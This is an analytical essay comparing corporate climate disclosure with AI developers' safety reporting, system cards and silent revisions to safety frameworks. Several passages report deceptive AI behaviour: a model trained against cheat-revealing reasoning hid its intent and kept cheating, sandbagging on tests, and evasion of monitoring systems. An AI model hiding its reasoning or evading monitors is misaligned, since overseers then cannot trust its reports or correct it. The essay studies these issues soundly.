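In the European count, companies disclosed 54.7% of the indicators on their own workforce in 2023, but only 8.3% of those on biodiversity and 5.6% of those on pollution. Some of these gaps are legitimate, since a bank, for example, has little pollution to report. Forster and colleagues suggest that gaps also arise because companies prefer widely accepted metrics that data providers and rating agencies ask for. If so, companies disclose a particular number when someone asks for it, as Kim's argument implies.

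The European data give little support to either theory about whether good or bad performers disclose more. Companies with the fewest public controversies disclosed slightly less than average, as legitimacy theory predicts, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other company characteristics. Companies with the best ESG ratings disclosed 39.4% more indicators than those with the worst in 2014, as signalling theory predicts, but only 6.8% more in 2023.

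These findings depend on how well a program can judge prose. Calamai and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found that programs recognise climate topics almost perfectly but are much worse at separating specific commitments from vague ones, a task on which human readers also disagree. Kim's findings on tables and numbers are therefore probably more reliable than those on specificity.

### Selective reporting under the TCFD

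The best evidence that companies choose which headings to fill in comes from the TCFD's early years. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler and colleagues (2022) examined whether companies disclosed more after publicly supporting the TCFD's recommendations. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk, then ran it on six years of annual reports from over 800 supporters, including years before the recommendations existed.

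In an article about the study, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold estimated that disclosure rose by about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020. The task force had estimated 6 points, using yes-or-no checks on a sample that included companies that were not its supporters. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Disclosure on strategy and on metrics and targets stayed low in every sector except energy and utilities.

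The difference between the headings matters because a company can describe the board committee that oversees climate risk without revealing how much money it could lose. Investors need the figures under the neglected headings to estimate that loss. Bingler and colleagues suspect that many supporters simply rearranged what they already published. They contrast this with France, where large financial institutions have had to report on climate risk since 2016. French companies disclosed more overall, and much more on strategy and metrics. This supports making reporting mandatory, but France is only one country, and its companies may have differed in other ways.

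The study also covered only annual reports, so it would miss emissions figures that a company published in a separate sustainability report or sent to CDP. Kim and colleagues, who read sustainability documents up to 2023, found TCFD adopters more willing to report bad news. The framework may have worked better later, or in other documents, than in the annual reports that Bingler and colleagues studied.

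In a follow-up study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) examined annual reports from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in rich countries. They found that only targeted climate engagement with companies was associated with less cheap talk. This is plausible because a company can endorse a framework without doing anything more, while someone who asks it a specific question can tell whether it has answered.

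If AI developers behave like the TCFD's supporters, their reports will probably contain the most detail on committees and procedures and the least on results that could count against them.

### How much AI developers disclose

The longest-running measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers started in 2023. It scores developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots) on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. The latest edition dates from December 2025.

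| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected what was public |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers collected the rest |

The average transparency score rose for a year and then fell almost to where it started. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the fall as a deterioration, but it uses rewritten indicators, several of them harder to satisfy, so the last two averages are not on the same scale.

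The list of companies changed too. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four newcomers scored 32 (DeepSeek), 26 (Alibaba) and 14 each (xAI and Midjourney). Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they appear to account for about half of the fall.

The 2024 average was also unusually high. Companies could earn points that year by including previously unpublished facts in the reports they submitted, and on average they released new information on 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only 30% of the companies researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting. The index therefore partly measures whether a company is willing to fill in a long questionnaire from academics.

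Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Changes in the indicators are unlikely to explain all of that drop, since IBM and Writer improved under the same indicators.

In 2025, developers revealed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Six of the thirteen developers, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing on basic information about the model itself, such as its size. Most published the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that these were of limited use to outsiders because developers often gave too little detail about their methods. None adequately disclosed how far its training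 data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

AI developers publish results as well as procedures, which differs somewhat from the pattern that Bingler and colleagues found. The facts they guard most closely would help a competitor, so their behavior fits Verrecchia's model better than greenwashing. The top of the index supports the same reading, since IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, which are better placed than ordinary chatbot users to ask a supplier what is in its product. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five came in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

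*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments in 2023 and 2024. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

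A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company could therefore have done everything it promised and still scored badly, so the average doesn't show that companies kept half their promises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and blame the design of the commitments, which included no way for anyone to monitor them. The study also shares two researchers and much of its method with the Transparency Index, so the two low averages don't independently confirm each other.

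### Small developers and frontier developers

Studies of model cards in general find plenty of technical detail and much less about safety. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. Together, the cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model, which makes them hard to compare.

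*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a larger count, which covered the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had some form of card, but only 376 had anything specifically about safety. Many safety sections included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but didn't describe a test or the conditions under which the model fails. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thorough its documentation was.

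These results fit Kim's account closely. Hugging Face provides a space for a card, and leaving it empty is conspicuous. Nearly all developers therefore fill it, but the content depends on their habits.

These results do not apply to the largest developers, whose reports have nearly the opposite fault. They cover safety at length, but the Transparency Index marks these developers down for secrecy about data and computing power. Mamirov and colleagues found long safety sections in the documentation for five frontier models from 2025. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covered biological risk, cyberattacks, deception and attempts by several outside organisations to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 gave the most detail about how the whole system behaves.

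The difference is probably economic. A developer that lets anyone download its model has already revealed much of what a technical description would, so it loses little by publishing one, whereas safety tests take time and money. A frontier developer has to run safety tests anyway, but describing how it trained the model could help its competitors.

Because of this difference, a developer's score depends heavily on what the researchers count. Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models with an automated system, in which three language models vote on whether the public documents cover each subject. xAI scored about 80%, among the best, but the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100 in the same year. The Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and critical risks, which frontier developers write about most, and it rewards detail regardless of the quality of the tests. The index gives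 about a third of its marks to the data, labour and computing power behind the model. A score of 80% on the Atlas therefore shows that a developer has written about the expected safety subjects, but not that a reader could check what the developer wrote.

### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Most published scores come without all the settings a reader would need to repeat the test. These settings include the prompt, the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none.

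Few results appear to have been checked by a second party. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Honest teams can get different scores by using different settings, so these differences do not show that anyone cheated, but they do make a single score in a system card weaker evidence than it looks when the settings are missing. The figures cover tests of all kinds, most of them unrelated to danger, and come from a community database that may lack some details developers published elsewhere.

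For dangerous capabilities, the most developed remedy is STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it includes sample answers that show good reporting. They wrote it because developers' reports often gave too little information for a third party to vouch for a test's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three frontier developers' reports from the spring of 2025. Those reports came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline for reporting before developers could follow the checklist.

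STREAM covers one topic and replaces a general request for quality with specific questions that a company has either answered or not, as Kim recommends for sustainability reports. A developer can still answer all 28 points about an easy test, a weakness STREAM shares with any checklist. It also applies only to what developers publish. Several already give fuller details to national AI safety institutes, so people outside the company may have seen the method even when the public account is thin.

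### Late and missing system cards

Kim's argument implies that pressure works best when the whole document is missing. Three cases from 2025 only partly support this. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House they would publish reports on significant new models, but xAI had not signed that commitment.

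Two of the three cards appeared after people complained, as we would expect when an omission is easy to see. OpenAI instead denied that the obligation applied. If a company can decide which releases the obligation covers, whether it has complied is no longer a simple yes-or-no question.

Since then the main developers have mostly published something. By the end of 2025, Mamirov and colleagues could compare documentation from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's account of Grok 4.1 focused on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and a delay like xAI's would now break the law. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI in August 2026 was about missing risk assessments, which suggests that the argument is moving from whether developers publish reports to what the reports contain.

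SB 53 also defines frontier models by a fixed threshold of computing power instead of leaving the definition to developers. That should settle cases like GPT-4.1, but outsiders can apply the threshold only if they know how much computing power went into a model, which is among the facts developers are least willing to disclose. For now, outsiders have to rely on developers to say which models the law covers.

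### Models used inside the company

Models that a developer keeps for its own staff, like those behind the attack on Hugging Face, may have no system card at all. SB 53's summaries of the risk from internal use go only to state officials. Under the EU's code, developers describe to the AI Office how a model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that neither set of rules specifies what details to give or what to make public.

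Developers have volunteered some facts about their internal use of AI. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely before the model was finished, and that it made them about four times as productive on average. Before that internal release, the company set aside 24 hours to test the model for misaligned behaviour. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), the review included checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents and disclosed that researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to debug the training of new versions of Codex.

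This resembles what the TCFD's supporters published. Readers learn that a review took place and that the tool is useful, but less about the company's exposure if the review missed something. Charnock and colleagues suggest more informative disclosures, such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and whether models typically work for minutes or days without human direction. A low share or a long period would look bad, which may be why developers prefer to describe procedures.

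Requiring developers to publish such figures could backfire. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from METR, which evaluates AI models, that developers might examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish what they found. The same problem arises in Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which a company prefers not to install a system for measuring its environmental effects.

An outsider with access can overcome some of these limits. In 2026 METR examined the strongest internal models of four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) in the first assessment of internal risk to cover several companies. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A company writing its own report might have missed or omitted them.

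### Redaction and security

Developers can also cite security as a reason for silence, which companies can rarely do for emissions figures. Silence on such a subject is hard to interpret, as the White House study shows. Companies averaged 17% on the commitment to protect model weights from theft, by far their worst result, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

Some of the eleven companies that scored zero may have neglected security. But a company with excellent security also has reason not to publish the details, and several of the eleven, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mostly use or adapt other developers' models. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, averaged a little over half the possible score. They described some of their protections without obvious harm, which suggests that a developer of frontier models can disclose something about its security.

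Charnock and colleagues offer a way to judge such omissions by distinguishing the training methods that shape a model's behaviour from the safeguards that catch particular violations. Publishing the training methods seldom reveals a specific weakness, but publishing the design of a monitoring system can show people, or a misaligned model, how to evade it. A developer therefore has a believable reason to withhold how its monitors work, but deserves more suspicion if it cites security to withhold its general approach to training or a headline result.

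Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a summary, redacted where necessary, and give the details to regulators and trusted evaluators over secure channels. This would protect secrets, but the public would have to rely on people who had seen the full version. Charnock and colleagues also admit that developers may still withhold information because they don't want regulators to see weak safeguards.

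### Findings against the developer's interest

Developers sometimes publish damaging results that outsiders could not have known about, which is the best evidence against treating AI safety reports as another form of greenwashing. OpenAI did so in March 2025, when Baker and colleagues published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. The researchers experimented with penalising a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

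No law required OpenAI to publish this. Outsiders would not have known about the experiment, so in Dye's model OpenAI could have kept quiet without penalty. The paper and the admissions in Google's and Anthropic's 2025 system cards suggest that several developers publish more than the simple theory predicts.

Less generous explanations for publishing the result may be partly right. Baker and colleagues used it to recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning, so the bad news supported a policy they favoured. Such a finding can also work as a signal in Spence's sense, since a developer has to test carefully to discover that a model is hiding something. Reporting a deliberate experiment in a research paper is also less awkward than admitting in a system card that a product on sale is unsafe.

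Sustainability reports do contain bad news, but usually of a different type. The nearest equivalent may be Scope 3 (value-chain) emissions. The European companies that Forster and colleagues studied reported Scope 3 emissions more than five times as high in 2023 as in 2014. According to LMU Munich, this was mainly because they had started counting more categories, not necessarily because they emitted more. Adding a category makes a company's record look worse, and many companies did so before any law required it. But they were filling in categories that others had defined and that investors were asking about, whereas OpenAI reported a problem that few readers would have known to ask about.

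The closer comparison is with the energy companies' early research on global warming, which also gave them private knowledge about the effects of their own product. AI developers have so far handled such knowledge better, although the comparison is not quite fair to the energy companies, whose findings threatened their whole business.

Nobody can tell from the published admissions how many others stayed private. Milgrom's salesman also looks honest to a buyer who does not know how many facts he has. Existing studies of AI documents don't help much, because they record whether a report covers a subject in enough detail, not how much of the news is bad. Kim's measures would fill part of that gap. As she points out, anyone can now use the same questions to analyze a dozen reports as easily as 15,000, so a researcher could apply her measures to every system card a developer has published. If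 the cards have grown longer while the share of bad news has shrunk, they are following the same pattern as sustainability reports.

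## How published targets and safety commitments are changed

Some researchers have followed the promises in sustainability reports and safety frameworks from one report or version to the next, because scoring a single report can't show what happens to them later. In both fields, companies often drop or loosen promises without clearly telling readers.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP they would cut their emissions by 2020. Each target covered at least 80% of the company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions and ran for more than three years. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

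By the companies' own figures, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) kept answering CDP's questionnaire but stopped mentioning the target and never disclosed whether they had met it. Jiang and colleagues say these targets "disappeared".

Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones, and as a group they cut emissions about as much as the companies that met their targets. But the researchers could calculate the results for targets on total emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed. In the energy industry, only two companies reported a miss, while about 39% let their targets disappear. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

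Companies said little about the targets they missed. Twelve issued press releases about the outcome, all for targets they had met. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. News media covered three of the 88 misses, all of which the companies had already admitted.

When companies missed their 2020 targets, their share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings and shareholder proposals did not change significantly. Yet their media coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no measurable consequences for missing it.

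FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions, in that news headlines reported that they had missed their targets. Over the next ten days, their shares fell by about 4% and 6%, respectively, relative to what the market's movements would predict. Shareholders submitted environmental proposals to both companies the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it.

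In Grossman's model, silence about these targets should have counted against the companies, since anyone could have known that they had results to disclose. But almost nobody was checking. Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure (34%) than in those without it (22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, although reported successes may also be less reliable where disclosure is voluntary.

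Other companies weaken their targets openly. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It lowered the figure to 25% in February 2023, citing the need for secure energy supplies, and abandoned the target two years later. Its chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, said BP had gone "too far, too fast" in expecting a quick energy transition. In March 2024 Shell changed its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells from a 20% cut to a 15–20% cut, and dropped a 45% target for 2035. It cited uncertainty about the pace of the transition. Because these changes were public, investors and campaigners could challenge them, which they could not do when a target quietly disappeared.

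### The silent revision rate

Most commitments in AI safety frameworks have no end date. A developer can replace its framework at any time, and readers then judge the developer against the new version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each change a reader could learn from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or announcement.

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of the frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Seven of them had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that the developer will do, aims to do or may do something.

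A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who is responsible, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a given result. Replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. Zhu then classified each material change as announced, partially announced or silent. A partial announcement names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without explaining how it changed.

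| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later version | Developer's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not to release a model at the "high" risk level | Can release it if safeguards lower the risk enough | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting" the schedule | Partially announced |
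| Google DeepMind | A threshold for accelerating AI research, with a doubling of the pace as an example | The same threshold without the figure | Says that thresholds were "sharpened" | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Does not mention it | Silent |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. If A changes are announced, P partially announced and S silent, there are two versions of the rate:

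strict rate = (P + S) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Microsoft's revision contained 21 material changes, of which 3 were announced, 5 partially announced and 13 silent. Its strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 18/21 (86%). Its lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 13/21 (62%).

Across the eight pairs for which the developer published an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. For about a third of the changes, readers could learn roughly where to look but not what had changed. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to about 71% and 43%.

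Across all twelve pairs, developers made 306 changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Developers also added 173 commitments. If we include those additions, such changes make up just under half of all material changes. The 75% figure therefore doesn't prove that frameworks became weaker overall, and a simple count can't settle the question, because one promise to stop training may matter more than ten new promises to publish something.

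Developers also mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but described them less clearly. On the lenient measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. On the strict measure, the figures were 70% and 52%. The strict gap appears in seven of the eight pairs, although some of those seven contain only two or four strengthenings.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first is that the people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings are reported less clearly. The second is that a company may promote what it adds and play down what it loosens, which would explain the difference in clarity. Zhu does not infer intent, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

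The main weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and other Claude models checked a sample. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has more framework versions in the study than any other developer. The models agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on which changes were material and in which direction they went. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

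The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict one. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Eight pairs are too few for confident comparisons between developers, and nobody has measured the same rate for other industries' policies. The study is good evidence that developers' accounts leave out a lot, but weaker evidence of how much.

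### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known change to a safety framework came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its first framework, from September 2023, committed it to pause scaling up its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. Version 2.2, from May 2025, specified that if a model in training matched or exceeded one that needed the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would "pause training" until it met that standard.

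Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, the company promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
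- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. It will delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic's policy does not promise a pause if a competitor is moving ahead quickly with weak safeguards, which is when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

The company argues that this is also when a pause could do harm, because if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless set the pace and the careful lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons: tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the US government was prioritizing competitiveness and growth, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are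 blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many readers thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's comparison of the policy's versions, Williams and Freund point to a footnote in version 2 that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. They disliked version 3 at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They later took a more positive view, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain its decisions to proceed. They also concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow in practice.

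That is a good argument for changing the policy in 2026, but it also counts against how Anthropic had presented the earlier one. Many people believed the commitment was binding, and Williams and Freund note that the company failed to correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. As with the 2020 climate targets, a company can benefit from a promise for years before keeping it requires any sacrifice.

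### Announced and silent weakening

Zhu classifies the end of the pause commitment as announced because Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. This standard is generous, since the announcement never uses the word "pause" and refers instead to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Anthropic had also promised to delete a model's weights in certain security situations. Zhu counts the removal of this promise as announced too, although the post mentions only the general category.

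Even by this standard, Anthropic left many of the other changes unexplained. Zhu found that 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 were silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. For example, Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

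Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to recording the differences from the previous version in its changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, describing the update as a "comprehensive rewrite" and linking to the announcement. Anthropic (2026) published redlines, copies that mark every edit, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, its largest revision.

Weakening a commitment silently is a different fault from weakening it openly, because readers may keep relying on a promise that no longer exists. If a developer announces that it will no longer pause, readers may think the decision is wrong, but they can judge its reasons and stop relying on the promise.

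Anthropic had already weakened the same commitment less openly. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it allowed itself to use interim measures if it couldn't implement the required ASL-3 safeguards immediately. Zhu treats this as a silent weakening of the original promise to pause. In the changelog, Anthropic wrote that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance, so the practical loss may have been small, but Anthropic did not mention it in the changelog.

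*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published by a coalition on 18 November 2026, accused Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with people who want AI built as fast as possible. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, specifically cited the dropped commitments to pause.

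Anthropic explained that decision publicly and newspapers reported it in February, so "quietly" is the wrong word for it. The word fits many of the smaller changes better. The complaint about branding doesn't depend on secrecy, because a company can openly weaken its promises and still benefit from a reputation that the old promises helped create.

The coalition singled out Anthropic because of that reputation. But other developers have explained far less. In June 2026 xAI dropped its numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a test called MASK in favor of a general standard of acceptable risk, and it published no account of the revision. If developers that explain their changes attract the most criticism, they have the same reason to keep quiet as a company that has missed a climate target.

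On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dropping the promise didn't stop Anthropic from pausing, since it had noted in April that it remained free to do so whenever it thought this appropriate. But the old commitment also covered training, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause at any time without breaking its policy.

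### Whether frameworks need to change

Developers can reply that a framework must change as they learn more, and Anthropic's early experience supports this. Its first policy required tests every three months and a safety margin between a model's measured abilities and the next threshold. The company found that the schedule encouraged rushed testing and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It replaced both rules in version 2.0 and disclosed where it had fallen short of the old ones, including a set of tests it finished three days late.

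The reply is less convincing when the reason for a change isn't new knowledge about risk. One of Anthropic's reasons in 2026 was a lesson about testing, that it was difficult to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It also cited competition and the political climate, which affected how hard the promise would be to keep but not how dangerous a model would be. BP and Shell similarly cited the pace of the energy transition, not new findings about the climate. These may still be good business reasons, and Anthropic's may even be good safety reasons, but readers need to know which reason applies to which commitment.

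New knowledge also doesn't explain why developers describe changes that weaken their commitments more vaguely than changes that improve them. A developer that learned a rule was unnecessary should be able to name the rule and explain what it learned.

### A duty to list every change

SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes to a framework, and the EU's code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy either requirement with a general account that doesn't identify individual changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

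Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work compared with testing a model. Even for Anthropic's version 3.0, the list would have had only 86 entries. It would also be easy to check, since the classifications by different models in Zhu's study matched closely, both on which changes were material and on whether they strengthened or weakened a commitment. The developer would still decide what to list, but anyone with both versions could point to an omission, which is much easier than proving that a phrase like "more flexible" is incomplete.

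Zhu would accept a redline instead of a list. In the one redlined revision Zhu traced, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted two of them by the strict measure. Redlines suit small edits like these. A list would be more useful for a major revision, because a redline would mark almost every line of a complete rewrite and wouldn't show whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker.

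A duty to list changes could lead developers to make fewer or vaguer promises, as could SB 53's ban on breaking a published framework. The risk seems worth taking, because a promise that a developer can remove unnoticed gives readers little protection.

The duty would also have to cover changes made without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same version label or web address, two of them with material changes. Developers would also need to keep old texts available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog against them. The EU's AI Office is better placed than the public to track changes, because developers that signed the code must send it every update. It could calculate the silent revision rate for each of them now,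 without a new law.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies announce the results of their climate targets on fixed dates, as they already do for earnings. A company that said nothing on the date, or a target that had disappeared, would then be easy to notice.

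## Reports compared with measured conduct

Comparing successive reports can reveal that a company changed a promise, but the evidence on whether it kept the promise usually comes from the company itself. Jiang and colleagues, for example, relied on companies' own figures to decide which 2020 emissions targets had been met. Sustainability researchers can test some claims more rigorously, because many companies must by law file pollution data, whatever they put in their reports. AI researchers have no comparable data and have had to learn mostly from accidents.

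### Compulsory data as a yardstick

The best-known source for comparing companies' sustainability reports with their conduct is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published in 1989. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the agency each year how much of it they released into the air, water and land. The law requires these disclosures, whereas companies choose what to include in a voluntary sustainability report.

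The inventory is independent of the sustainability report but not of the company, since factories calculate their own releases and often estimate them. EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011), a workshop summary, records the economist Linda Bui's concerns that estimation methods had changed over the years and that companies often replaced the staff who filed the figures. Bui still found the data fairly robust. The inventory doesn't cover carbon dioxide, so researchers need another source to check climate claims.

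For American power companies, that source is a yearly filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which includes the fuel each company burned. A company officer and an outside accountant must certify it, and the officer and the company can face significant penalties. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* (Kim and Lyon, 2014) explains how to calculate emissions from fuel use. Power companies had no economical way to capture carbon in the years the paper studied, so the carbon in the fuel ended up in the air. Coal that supplies 0.1 quadrillion British thermal units of heat contains about 2.6 million tonnes of carbon. Carbon dioxide weighs about 3.7 times as much as the carbon in it, so burning that coal emits about 9.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Natural gas supplying the same heat emits about 5.4 million tonnes.

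### The voluntary greenhouse gas registry

A 1992 law created a registry in which American companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to the Department of Energy. Companies joined for the publicity and for better relations with regulators, and some hoped that a future climate law would give them credit for early cuts.

The rules let a company report on all its operations or only on projects it selected, and measure a cut against a past year or against a hypothetical level of emissions. Suppose a power company's emissions rose from 10 million tonnes to 11 million because demand grew, while a new turbine emitted 200,000 tonnes less than the old one would have. The company could truthfully report a cut of 200,000 tonnes and leave out the increase.

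*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared what power companies told the registry with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. Non-participants' emissions fell. Joining made no significant difference to how a company's carbon intensity changed. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), which describes an early version of the study, emissions had actually increased in 323 of the 550 reports the researchers examined. Lyon blamed the rules and said the problem was "not that companies are lying".

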